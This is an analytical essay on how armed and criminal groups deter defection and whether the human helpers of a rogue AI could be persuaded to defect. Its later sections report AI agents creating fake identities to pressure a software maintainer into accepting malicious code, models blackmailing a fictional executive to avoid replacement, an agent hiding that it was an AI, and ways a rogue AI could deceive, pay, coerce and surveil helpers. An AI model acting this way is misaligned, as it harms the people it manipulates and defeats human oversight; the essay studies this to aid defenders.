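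Threatening to punish deserters works only if members who obey are safe. In *¿Por qué los rebeldes dejan de luchar?*, the Spanish version of their study of the FARC, Nussio and Ugarriza (2022) conclude that the group's decline made its threats less credible, even though executions increased as the army closed in. Commanders killed people over rumors and old offenses, so staying loyal no longer kept a fighter safe.

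In the example from the first section, with L = 10, D = 40 and S = 2, a member leaves if he puts p above 0.84. If execution squads raise D to 60, the threshold rises to 62/70, or 0.89, and fewer people leave. But if the squads also make life in the group so frightening that S falls to −20, the threshold drops to 40/70, or 0.57, and more people leave than before the executions began.

Purges have destroyed whole units. In late 1985 and early 1986, the leaders of the Ricardo Franco Front, which had broken away from the FARC, became convinced that their ranks were full of army spies. They tortured and killed about 164 of their own fighters near the town of Tacueyó, and the group never recovered. Around the same time, the Communist Party of the Philippines killed hundreds of its own people on the island of Mindanao as suspected informers. Its membership there reportedly fell from about 9,000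 to 3,000 within months, far more than the killings alone could explain. Both groups were hunting spies rather than deserters, but the purges gave innocent members good reason to leave.

### Revenge on relatives

Tommaso Buscetta's enemies in the Sicilian Mafia killed two of his sons, his brother, a son-in-law and several nephews. Most of these murders took place in 1982, almost two years before he started talking to Giovanni Falcone, so they weren't revenge for his testimony, but they left him with little reason to protect the organization. In December 1984, after Buscetta had begun to cooperate, gunmen killed his brother-in-law Pietro Busetta, but Buscetta kept testifying.

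Francesco Marino Mannoia, who refined heroin for Cosa Nostra, also turned to the state after losing a relative. His brother Agostino, another mafioso, disappeared in April 1989, and Mannoia began to cooperate that October. In November, gunmen killed his mother, his sister and his aunt, but he did not retract his testimony.

The Mafia also used relatives as hostages. In November 1993, Giuseppe Di Matteo's father was giving evidence about Falcone's murder. Men dressed as police officers kidnapped the boy by telling him they were taking him to see his father. They hoped to make his father retract his evidence, but failed. Giovanni Brusca later ordered the boy's murder, and the three men who carried it out eventually became collaborators themselves.

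These cases may understate how well revenge worked, because mafiosi who kept quiet because of what happened to Mannoia's mother left no testimony, and nobody knows how many there were. But revenge seems to work best as a threat. Once the killers have carried it out, the witness has less to lose and a stronger motive to talk. Vigna adds that some mafiosi turned to the state to protect themselves and their families because they thought their own accomplices were watching them.

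### Attacks on the program

The Viet Cong tried to discredit Chieu Hoi by showing that ralliers weren't safe even in government hands. Chaput, who relied on American military intelligence, reports that the Viet Cong assassinated 88 ralliers in 1968 while officials were still processing them at the centers. That was about one in 200 of that year's ralliers, not counting those murdered after release. By November 1969, the Viet Cong had attacked 29 reception centers, a large share of the network in a country of 44 provinces, and destroyed some of them. That month they also tried and failed to kill the minister in charge of the program.

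The Viet Cong held classes to train agents to pose as ralliers, as defectors to the government were called. The agents were to get government papers, then send back information or find a place in the army or a government agency. Even a few such agents could do damage, because officials who suspect every rallier will treat the genuine ones worse. The Viet Cong also copied the government's offer, which the Americans called Reverse Chieu Hoi. They promised forgiveness to soldiers, officials and villagers who came over to them, whatever post they had held. Chaput found almost no information on how many people accepted.

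The government responded by sending more and better-armed propaganda teams to the ralliers' hamlets and to contested areas. Arrivals more than doubled in 1969, so the attacks hadn't stopped people from defecting. The extra teams may not have caused the increase, since the government was also taking over much of the Mekong Delta that year. Chaput treats the Viet Cong's reaction as a sign that they considered the program a serious threat, which seems right because they diverted fighters and trained agents to counter it.

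### Blood ties in the 'Ndrangheta

A clan of the Calabrian 'Ndrangheta usually grows out of a single family, and marriages tie the clans to one another. A member who cooperates may have to accuse his father, his brothers and his wife's relatives. If he has children, the people he accuses may be looking after them.

Kinship helps explain why the 'Ndrangheta long produced few collaborators, but it may explain less than people often assume, because prosecutors had also charged fewer of its members. The group's share of the collaborators under protection in Italy rose from 12 percent in 2008 to 18 percent in 2024.

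Relatives of two women from the town of Rosarno used the women's children to put pressure on them. Giuseppina Pesce, who had three children, began to cooperate in 2010, withdrew under this pressure the next spring, and resumed a few months later. Her testimony helped convict several close relatives. Maria Concetta Cacciola left her children with her parents when she entered protection in 2011. The family used them to draw her home, and she died that August after swallowing acid. A court later convicted her parents and brother over their treatment of her, and prosecutors have investigated whether she was murdered.

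Recruiting within families also limits the clan's choice of capable people, and a relative who does talk has heard its secrets since childhood. Since 2012 the juvenile court in Reggio Calabria has moved some children away from mafia families when it judged them to be in danger, and some of their mothers have asked to leave too. The evidence for this policy is mostly individual cases, but the policy addresses the reason both Pesce and Cacciola went back.

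### Members who know very little

A group can also limit how much a defector can reveal. The Red Brigades, an Italian left-wing terrorist group, divided themselves into columns by city and told members to learn as little as possible about one another. This protected the group fairly well against defections by ordinary members, but not by leaders. Patrizio Peci, who ran the Turin column, began to cooperate with the authorities in 1980, and his information led to dozens of arrests. The Red Brigades kidnapped and killed his brother Roberto in 1981. Many more members still cooperated after parliament expanded the rewards for doing so in 1982.

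The 'Ndrangheta hides its higher ranks from the members below them. Bernardo Provenzano, who led Cosa Nostra after the arrests and betrayals of the early 1990s, hid the names of new recruits from many existing members and sent his orders by courier in small typed notes. This secrecy leaves low-ranking members with only weak evidence against the boss. In Piccolo and Immordino's model, such witnesses need the most leniency.

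But people who can't meet or learn one another's names struggle to run a business or a war. Provenzano's notes were slow and left a written record, which mafiosi normally avoid. Police found many of the notes when they captured him in 2006. States can also get around secrecy by collecting small pieces of information from many people, as Colombia did in thousands of debriefings, or by starting with a courier and working up the hierarchy.

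### Moving families and keeping defectors secret

Vigna writes that the Mafia retaliated for collaborators' testimony with dozens of murders of collaborators, their friends and their relatives, and that these killings forced Italy to pass its 1991 protection law. The state took far more relatives than witnesses into protection, and it still protects about three relatives for each collaborator. Moving a family takes away the group's easiest targets and one of a witness's main reasons to stay silent.

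Life under protection is hard on children, who made up 45 percent of the people protected when Vigna wrote in 2005. They had to hide who they were at school, often in a region with a different dialect. Some families split up because one parent was in prison or disagreed with the other's decision to cooperate.

Relocation can fail through carelessness. On Christmas Day 2018, gunmen killed Marcello Bruzzese, the brother of a 'Ndrangheta collaborator, outside his home in Pesaro, hundreds of miles from Calabria. He was living there under state protection, but his real name was on the doorbell. The new identities in the American program are meant to prevent this risk.

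Defectors are safest when their former comrades don't know they have changed sides. American courts can seal the papers that show a defendant is cooperating. Prisoners responded by demanding to see new inmates' court records and treating a sealed document as proof of betrayal. A Federal Judicial Center survey published in 2016 found hundreds of reports of threats or harm to cooperators over about three years, including dozens of killings. Sealing can hide a witness's cooperation before trial, but not once he testifies in open court.

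An insider can hide his cooperation for longer if he remains in the group as an agent, but the state may have to let crimes happen to avoid exposing him. In Northern Ireland, a British army agent known as Stakeknife worked in the IRA unit that hunted informers. In 2024 a police investigation concluded that his work had probably led to more deaths than it prevented.

### Threats to Colombian defectors

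The best recent evidence on reprisals comes from Colombia's program for people who leave active armed and criminal groups. *Persistent Insecurity Challenges Impacting Defection Pathways Out of Armed and Criminal Groups*, a UNIDIR report (Rivas, Olaya and colleagues, 2026), combines two surveys of participants. The 2022 survey, described earlier, covered 50 people, almost everyone then in the program. A 2025 survey covered 102 of the 1,399 active participants.

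In 2022, 30 of the 50 respondents (60 percent) had received threats since entering the program, and 28 of those 30 blamed the group they had left. In 2025, 44 percent of the 102 respondents had received threats. They most often blamed the Clan del Golfo (32 percent) and Iván Mordisco's faction of FARC dissidents (30 percent). The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the program became safer. Even a random sample of 102 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and the people in most danger were the hardest to interview because they changed their phone numbers, moved to other cities or refused to talk to strangers. Only seven of the original 50 took part again, and staff said that one of the others had been murdered.

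Moving to a city offered less safety than participants had hoped. Forty-two percent had changed homes because of security problems, but threats still reached some of them by phone or at work, far from their old group's territory. Nearly two-thirds of those who had been threatened said they were sometimes or usually afraid to go out, which made it harder to earn a living. The monthly allowance is about $128, roughly a third of the minimum wage, so some participants share a home to save on rent. This makes it easier to find several defectors at once.

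The armed groups used offers as well as threats. Sixty-one percent of the 2025 sample had been invited to return to an armed group, about twice the share among the former FARC members whom Olaya and colleagues surveyed. The questions and samples differ, but it makes sense that people who betray an active group attract more attention than people whose whole group disbanded.

Rivas and colleagues argue that insecurity discourages people from leaving. This is plausible, but their surveys can't measure it because everyone they interviewed had already left. They have more direct evidence that threats disrupt the program. Of the 45 people who had received threats and answered the question, 36 percent said the threats had at least sometimes affected their participation. Staff also said some people had quit the program after the first survey.

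The state added to the danger by asking defectors for information without making clear when they could stop giving it. Soldiers sometimes promised money that never came, and 55 percent of respondents didn't know what legal benefits they were getting. The reintegration agency can pay for an emergency move, and in exceptional cases it keeps paying the allowance when threats stop someone from attending. Participants didn't mention the continued allowance when describing how they coped, so many may not have known about it.

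### Former FARC members killed since 2016

By most counts, more than 500 of the roughly 14,000 people who disarmed under the FARC accord have since been murdered. The UN Verification Mission in Colombia counts only killings it has verified. Diario Libre's *Más de 500 exguerrilleros firmantes del acuerdo de paz en Colombia* (2026) gives the total kept by the ombudsman, the country's human rights monitor. Blu Radio's *Más de 500 firmantes de paz han sido asesinados en Colombia* (2026) gives a count from a legal defense service for former combatants, and Caracol Radio's *JEP alerta por amenazas y asesinatos contra firmantes del Acuerdo de Paz* (2026) gives the latest count, from the Special Jurisdiction for Peace.

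| Who counted | Up to | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| UN Verification Mission | March 2026 | 491 |
| Ombudsman | July 2026 | 521 |
| Legal defense service | August 2026 | 512 |
| Special Jurisdiction for Peace | November 2026 | 533 |

By the highest figure, about one in 26 has died this way. The UN Verification Mission in Colombia recorded 45 killings in 2025, 36 percent more than in 2024. That is over 300 for every 100,000 people who disarmed, more than ten times Colombia's overall murder rate. Part of the gap exists because many former guerrillas are men living in regions where armed groups are fighting. Killings seem to have fallen in 2026, when the special court counted 18 by mid-November.

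Many of these murders may not be punishment for leaving. The FARC no longer exists as an army, and the ombudsman holds drug traffickers and FARC dissidents mainly responsible, as they fight over illegal businesses. A dissident commander might kill a former comrade because he refused to rejoin, helped a rival or got in the way of a drug route. But a fighter thinking of leaving may not care about the motive, because he can see that people who gave up their guns were often unable to protect themselves.

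The state often knew where former combatants were in danger. According to La Opinión's *67% de los homicidios de firmantes ocurrió en municipios con alertas tempranas* (2026), 67 percent of the 521 victims in the ombudsman's count died in municipalities where an official warning about risks to former combatants was in force. Such warnings naturally cover the most violent places, so this figure doesn't show that they were useless. But the ombudsman's office also reviewed how authorities had responded to them, and rated compliance as low in 30 of 38 reviews and high in none.

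The strongest protection has reached only small numbers of people. Officials and the UN mission carried out at least 70 emergency evacuations in 2025. Caracol Radio reports that 1,513 soldiers and police officers accompany the 1,548 former guerrillas who live in the old camps, almost one guard each. Most former members live elsewhere and can't expect that level of protection.

Some of the protection the accord promised has also proved temporary. In January 2026, President Petro's government abolished the special unit that guarded former FARC members, according to El Espectador's *Preocupación por seguridad de ex-FARC crece tras eliminación de esquema especial* (2026). Rodrigo Londoño, the FARC's last commander, demanded that Petro reverse the decision and said armed groups were offering former fighters money based on their years of experience. The draft 2027 budget would cut the reintegration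 agency's investment funds by 79 percent, and the ombudsman warned that this could affect the money for moving people in danger. Petro's successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, has promised members of armed groups "the grave or prison". That gives them more reason to leave, but the state may have less money to protect those who do.

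## Who would work for a rogue AI, and why?

A government can weaken a guerrilla army or a mafia by persuading enough of its members to leave. A rogue AI, meaning an AI system that pursues its own aims outside the control of any lawful operator, would be software and might have no members. A defection program could hurt a rogue AI only if the AI depended on human helpers, whether or not they knew they were working for it.

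As of November 2026, nobody had publicly reported an organized group of people following a rogue AI, and it is debatable whether a rogue AI has ever existed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* calls this obedience rather than rebellion, because the agents were trying to do better at a task people had given them. That seems right about their aims, but an agent that uses forbidden means to complete an assigned task may also try to get people to help, as happened elsewhere that month.

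### What an AI would need people for

AI agents can do plenty of damage on their own. PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) describes agents that hacked without human supervision. But an AI runs on chips that people have to house, power, cool and repair.

A rogue AI also can't sign a lease or open a bank account in its own name because, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), no legal system grants personhood to an AI that hires workers. Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run small businesses, has a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. Luna claimed to have signed the shop's lease, but the law required a human notary, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs is the legal employer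 of the shop's workers.

An AI without a company behind it might use someone else's name. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes the mathematician Hannah Fry's experiment with an agent called Cass and mentions "borrowed identities" among the problems it raised. A false identity may be enough for an online form, but a landlord who wants to meet his tenant will expect a person.

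People inside an organization can also provide access that an outsider lacks. Martin and Mercer (2025) write in *I'm Sorry Dave* that the insiders who could do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outsider, such as a crime group or a foreign intelligence service. A sufficiently capable AI could in principle recruit and direct insiders in the same way.

The number of people an AI needs depends partly on how long it has to keep running. It may need only money and an account to run on rented servers for a month, but to run for decades it would need power stations, chip factories and the people who maintain them, unless machines could do that work.

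### How far could robots end that need?

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, gave Fortune a rough guess at how soon AI could completely replace a company's people: zero years for a vending machine business, two for something like Walmart and five for health care. He may be optimistic, since his company's business is AI-run firms. His own cafés still need baristas because, he joked, "there's no API for a coffee maker", meaning no software connection that would let an agent operate one.

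Robots work best on repetitive tasks in places designed for them. Finding a leak under the floor of an unfamiliar building is much harder, so automation will probably replace repair and construction workers later than warehouse staff. Better robots also wouldn't give an AI the right to sign a contract, because that depends on the law. Automation could still reduce the number of helpers an AI needs from thousands to a handful, who would be easier for the AI to find and hide.

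### Five kinds of helper

People might help a rogue AI for at least five reasons, and one person can have several. For example, someone who takes money for an errand may also not know who is paying.

| Helper | What he believes | Why he helps |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived | He is dealing with a person or a legitimate project | The request seems reasonable |
| Paid | It is a job, whoever the employer is | Money |
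| Coerced | He is doing something wrong | Fear of what will happen if he refuses |
| Convinced or attached | The AI deserves his help | He shares its aims or cares about it |
| Owner | The system is his | He wants it to beat its rivals |

### The deceived

An AI could get help from people who would never knowingly work for it. The best evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI. In July 2026 it ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

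In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Maintainers, often volunteers, decide which changes such projects accept. The agent created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour. Its investigation has found no resulting harm.

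Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. But AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. In its technical paper, which Willison quotes, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people. AISI saw no clear sign of similar behavior outside tests.

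The incident is good evidence that a current model can try to trick someone into helping it, but it doesn't show how often models would try or people would fall for it. The maintainer's refusal is encouraging, but AISI was less reassured, because in several cases only an alert human had prevented a worse outcome.

One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left. A rogue AI might therefore recruit other AI systems for some of the work it would otherwise need people to do.

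Deception can also be milder. Luna did not tell job applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. RetailWire quotes its reasoning that the information would "likely deter good applicants". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public record of harm involving AI. Its entry on the shop, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), classes Luna's lying and its surveillance of workers as harm that had already happened. The job was lawful, but many applicants would have wanted to know that Luna was an AI.

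### The paid

According to Semafor, AI safety activists have often warned that an AI without a body could still be dangerous because it could pay people to work for it. In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman opened to let AI agents hire people for ordinary errands. An agent helping to run a convention found that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver some.

It is hard to say how many of the site's employers are AI agents. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 jobs publicly visible on February 20 and found that 99 of them, about a third, were posted through software connections rather than the ordinary web page. The paper calls this a minimum for automated posting, since a bot can also use the web page. Fewer than 99 may have come from AI agents, though, because a person can write a simple program that posts jobs.

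Workers couldn't tell whether a person or an AI had posted a job either. The site labeled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 jobs, including all 99 that came through software. By the end of May, some accounts had an agent or bot label. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 jobs and found 72 from such accounts, under only 20 different names. Users or the platforms supply these labels, so the labels don't prove that an AI was in charge.

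Nearly half of the 779 jobs required the worker to do something in the physical world, and 31 percent asked for proof of identity. Jobs from accounts labeled as agents or bots were more likely to involve physical action, proof of location or repeated checks (75 percent, against 55 percent for those labeled human). This fits the idea that agents hire people for things they can't do themselves, but the comparison rests on only 20 names, and YeckehZaare chose it after seeing the data.

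Many people seem willing to take the work. RentAHuman claims more than 776,000 sign-ups, and the 303 jobs in the February sample had drawn 50,953 applications. Much less work was available. A WIRED reporter who offered himself for five dollars an hour earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. An agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material for an AI startup, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. YeckehZaare found two rival sites almost empty.

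Mehta and Deshkumar judged about one in six of the February jobs to be a security risk, for example because they involved fraud. Their clearest evidence of abuse points to human criminals using the site's automation, and they found only suggestive signs of agents acting beyond what their users wanted.

People who work for an AI may feel no particular loyalty to it. An employee at Luna's shop told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and described his manager as nearly a non-entity. His job was lawful and had a human company behind it, so his experience is weak evidence of who would accept money for a crime. But organized crime has never had much trouble finding people who would, and an AI with money presumably could too.

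### The coerced

An AI could also threaten people. The evidence for this comes mainly from simulations. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several developers worked as agents at fictional companies. Some of the models blackmailed an executive who was about to replace them.

The executive was fictional, and Anthropic designed the tests to leave the models few other ways to reach their goals. The tests therefore show that models can produce a threat, but not that a real person would give in. Threats are also risky for an AI that needs to stay hidden, because a frightened person may go to the police. Coercion may be more useful for getting one thing from a person than for keeping a helper for years.

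### The convinced and the attached

Since at least 2025, some writers on AI risk have argued, not always entirely seriously, that some people would side with a rogue AI. They distinguish people who agree with the AI's goals from people who care about the AI itself and would support it whatever its goals were. Their argument relies largely on the popularity of AI companions and virtual celebrities, and they admit they can't estimate how many people would side with the AI.

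Some people already hold milder versions of the first group's views. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity rather than resist it. He wasn't asking anyone to help an AI break the law, but someone with more radical views might be willing to.

In a few real cases, people have acted out of attachment to a chatbot or concern for it. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient and said he had found it a lawyer at its request. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. These efforts were open and lawful, and far less serious than sabotage.

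In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He was mentally ill and had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot that encouraged him. The plan was his own, so he wasn't really working for the chatbot, but the case is a reason to take emotional attachment seriously as a motive.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT, that an AI could learn from its conversations how to influence people's emotions and beliefs, and so do great harm without a robot body. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that measured part of this ability. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100,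 discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something nonpolitical.

The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people compared with the control, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's additional shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
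| Top amateurs from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes. Some came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, and still trailed it by 4.1 points.

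The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote and how fast. It wrote 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54, almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuasion closely tracked the number of factual claims in a conversation, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People were also bad at noticing their partner's false claims.

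The fourth experiment used real money, which makes it more relevant to human helpers. People talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

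Giving up a few pence for a respected charity is very different from risking prison for a machine. The participants had also signed up for a paid study and talked to a stranger, usually for less than 15 minutes. The results are therefore weak evidence that an AI could recruit committed followers through argument alone. The experiments also didn't test the situation that worries people most, where someone talks to the same AI every day for years. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the real-world effect may depend on how often people talk to AI.

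### The owner who wants his system to win

The most useful helper might be the person or company that already owns the system. An owner has a bank account, premises, employees and the legal right to sign documents, which is nearly everything an AI lacks. Andon Labs lawfully provides these for Luna and guarantees the workers' pay. A less careful owner could provide them without the protections.

Bengio gives several reasons why someone might create a dangerous AI or let one develop. A few people might build one out of hatred. Companies fighting for market share and armies preparing for cyberwar might give their systems more autonomy because it makes them stronger, without intending a catastrophe. He also mentions a figure from science fiction, the scientist who feels like a parent toward his creation. Competition is the most plausible of these motives because it requires no unusual psychology.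 An owner whose income depends on a system has a reason to dismiss signs that it is out of control.

It can be hard to tell when an AI's owner or user becomes its helper. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree*, reports on a cybercriminal who used AI agents to attack more than 100 companies. If the agents had begun choosing their own targets and he had kept them running for a share of the proceeds, he would also have been working for them, and he might not have noticed.

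## Could people working for a rogue AI be brought over?

Some writers on AI risk argue that a rogue AI would start with an advantage over anyone trying to stop it, because it could break the law and they couldn't. It could copy itself to servers it hacked and hire people with money from hacked accounts. A defensive AI that follows its operators' instructions would have to stay within the law, since courts could hold those operators liable. Lawful defenders would have other strengths, such as public credibility, a large workforce and cooperation from the authorities. These writers think it is uncertain which side would have the advantage overall.

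The law partly favors defenders trying to win over a rogue AI's helpers. A rogue AI can pay a helper or try to hide him, but only a government can promise not to prosecute him. A private security firm can't make that promise either, but it could pay for information or warn people that they are working for a rogue AI.

The law also limits what defenders can do. Police generally need evidence of a crime before they can act, and their powers stop at the border. If an AI gained power entirely through lawful contracts, its helpers would have committed no crime for the state to pardon, and the police would have little to threaten them with.

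No government has tried to win over a rogue AI's helpers, so predictions about how they would respond are inferences from the behavior of guerrillas, mafiosi and spies, who worked for humans.

### What would move each kind of helper

Under the leaving condition, a member leaves when p, the chance that the state keeps its promise, is above (S + D) / (L + D). Here L is the value of his new life, D is the harm from a broken promise, and S is the value of staying. The table applies this condition to the five kinds of helper. The second column is inference, and the third gives the experience that the inference is based on.

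| Helper | What would probably move him | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived | The truth, and an assurance that he won't face charges | Guerrillas whose commanders lied about what the army did to deserters |
| Paid | A pardon and lawful money, mostly once the police have identified him | Arrested mafiosi |
| Coerced | Protection for him and his family | Mafia collaborators who feared for their relatives |
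| Convinced or attached | Proof that the AI has betrayed its cause, or a promise about its fate; many would refuse | Believers who left the FARC or al-Shabaab; none for attachment |
| Owner | The threat of losing his business | Paramilitary and guerrilla commanders |

A **deceived** helper has no decision to make until he learns whom he is working for. Suppose a technician maintains servers for what he thinks is an ordinary company. The job is worth 5 to him. Reporting it would be worth 3 if the police didn't charge him and −10 if they did. He would report it only if he put the chance of avoiding charges above a threshold of 15/13, which is more than 1, so no promise could persuade him. If he then learns that he is serving a rogue AI and could go to prison for continuing, staying might be worth −10. The threshold drops to zero, and he reports it even if he barely trusts the police.

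He may not need a pardon for his earlier work, because most serious crimes require knowledge or intent, but telling him so would still help. Convincing him that the warning is real would be harder. An AI that can invent identities to pressure a software maintainer, as an agent did in the British tests, could also fake a police warning or tell its helpers that genuine warnings are fake. A visit from an officer would be harder to imitate. In Vietnam, too, a living rallier in his own village was more convincing than a leaflet.

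A **paid** helper may have no loyalty to overcome, but the AI can raise his pay. Say his pay is worth 10 and his fear of prison takes away 4, so staying is worth 6. If L is 12 and D is 8, he leaves when p is above 0.70. If the AI doubles his pay, staying is worth 16, and he stays even if he is certain the state will keep its promise. If the state then adds 10 to its reward, the threshold falls only to 0.80. That is still above the original 0.70 because he is already getting the AI's money, but he gets the state's only if it keeps its word.

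The government can do better by making prison more likely. If the police identify the helper and his fear of prison rises from 4 to 20, staying is worth nothing even at double pay. With the original reward, the threshold is then 0.40. This is why prosecutors usually bargain with mafiosi after arresting them, and it suggests a public offer of money would work poorly without investigations. The police could also confiscate stolen money the AI had paid him, but he could keep a lawful reward.

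A **coerced** helper already wants to leave, and protection matters more to him than money. If the AI is threatening to reveal a crime, a prosecutor can greatly weaken the threat by granting him immunity for that crime. The state can't do much about a threat to reveal an affair. The AI would need a machine or another person to carry out a physical threat. Moving him could put him out of a hired attacker's reach, but a new identity may not last long if the AI can search cameras and public databases for his face.

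Some **convinced** helpers would probably refuse any offer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people might help an AI undermine human control because they think less control is desirable, or might try to remove restrictions on an AI because they are attached to it. It also says that nobody knows how common these motives are. Beliefs can also lead people to leave, as they did for some al-Shabaab members. A helper who thinks the AI will end poverty might leave if he sees proof that it has robbed poor people. The AI would probably argue back, and models have out-argued champion debaters. But the effect of those arguments faded over the following months, so keeping him away from the AI might help more than arguing with him.

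Someone attached to the AI may care most about what the defenders will do to it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A government could similarly promise to store a rogue AI offline instead of deleting it. That might persuade a few people to defect, but a stored copy would be dangerous if anyone stole it.

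An owner who doesn't realize that his system is out of control may only need to see evidence. If he agrees to shut it down, the defenders don't need a legal way to force him. An owner who wants the system to take power is more like a guerrilla commander, with a lot to lose and the worst crimes to answer for. His employees are better targets. Mulligan (2026) writes in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, that many potential spies in the AI industry feel conflicted about their work. He suggests that some would respond better to an appeal about developing AI with care than to one about beating China. Engineers who maintain a system for a reckless owner might respond to a similar appeal.

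### What helpers could give the defenders

A rogue AI might hide its traces online, but the machines it runs on have to be somewhere. The person who rented the building knows the address, and the person who opened the bank account knows the name on it. A technician may have met other technicians. Defenders could use this information to cut off the AI's power or freeze its money without understanding the AI itself.

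Helpers could also reveal who was behind an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which players wanted to prepare for conflict with China if it had launched the attack, but to cooperate with China if a rogue AI had. They couldn't easily do both. A helper who could show who had hired him, and for what, might make the choice easier, though he might not know who had hired him.

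Mulligan argues that as AI improves, it will spread disinformation and make technical spying cheap for everyone, so human sources whose reliability officers have tested over time will become more valuable. His argument is about spying on foreign governments, but it probably also applies to a rogue AI that can fake its own records.

The state's promises should also be easier to enforce than the AI's. Collaborators in Italy can take the government to court, and an American cooperator has a lawyer who will remember if a prosecutor cheats him. Someone cheated by a rogue AI would find it hard to complain to the police. The AI could avoid this problem by paying him in advance, but it can't guarantee what will happen to him once it no longer needs him.

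Progress in robotics would strengthen that worry. Robots that can do repairs reduce the AI's need for people, which weakens the case for a defection program. They also give each remaining helper a reason to leave before the AI replaces him, while his information is still valuable. The offer would therefore be most useful while the AI still depends on people.

Even the possibility of defection could hurt the AI. If it told each helper less to limit what an informer could reveal, the work would go more slowly. If it punished people on suspicion, it might frighten away loyal helpers, as purges did in Colombia and the Philippines. This is one of the weaker analogies, because the commanders who ordered those purges were frightened, and an AI might weigh its suspicions more calmly.

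### Reasons it might fail

A rogue AI could watch its helpers more closely than any guerrilla commander could. Mulligan describes how AI can search huge amounts of camera footage and travel data for signs of espionage, including footage recorded weeks before anyone became suspicious. But he notes that a spy may hide a message in a discarded paper cup, and a security service can't investigate everyone who drops litter. It can, however, investigate every cup that a known intelligence officer drops. A rogue AI would similarly know whom to watch, since it would know who was knowingly helping it, and it might control the phones it used to instruct them.

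But an AI that can watch a helper can't necessarily stop him from defecting. A FARC deserter might have had to walk for days through territory the group controlled, while a technician in a city can walk into a police station. Surveillance is more dangerous for a helper who keeps working for the AI while secretly informing on it, or who has to leave his family behind. Mulligan thinks old methods that don't need electronics, such as passing a note by hand, will become more useful to spies. They would also suit helpers who secretly inform on an AI.

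The AI could also tell each person almost nothing. Someone who accepts a delivery job online may know one address but not what was in the box. His information wouldn't justify the cost of a new identity, and if the AI never hires him again, he has nothing to leave. Colombia's debriefings showed that many small pieces of information can be valuable together, so the police might do better to pay people like him small sums for tips and save witness protection for those who know more.

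Paying for tips attracts liars. Chieu Hoi drew false defectors, and Mulligan warns that AI makes such fraud easier because it can invent a consistent story and the photographs and documents to support it. A rogue AI could also send false defectors to mislead investigators about where to look. Police can check some claims by visiting a building, but shutting down a hospital's servers on a false tip could kill people.

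The most serious problem may be that defection programs work slowly. Colombia's program for deserters worked over many years, and an Italian collaborator gets 180 days to disclose what he knows. In the RAND scenario, uncontrolled AI agents were taking over factories within a week of the first attack. No government could design and advertise an offer in that time, and even an existing offer would probably bring in few people before the crisis was decided. A defection program makes more sense against an AI that spends months or years gathering resources.

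Leniency could also help the AI recruit, because people who expect a pardon may accept lower pay. In the economic models, it can help a mafia boss in the same way. A government could limit this effect by pardoning only what people did before a fixed date. But people the AI recruited later would have less reason to come forward, so the government would need a separate, less generous offer for them.

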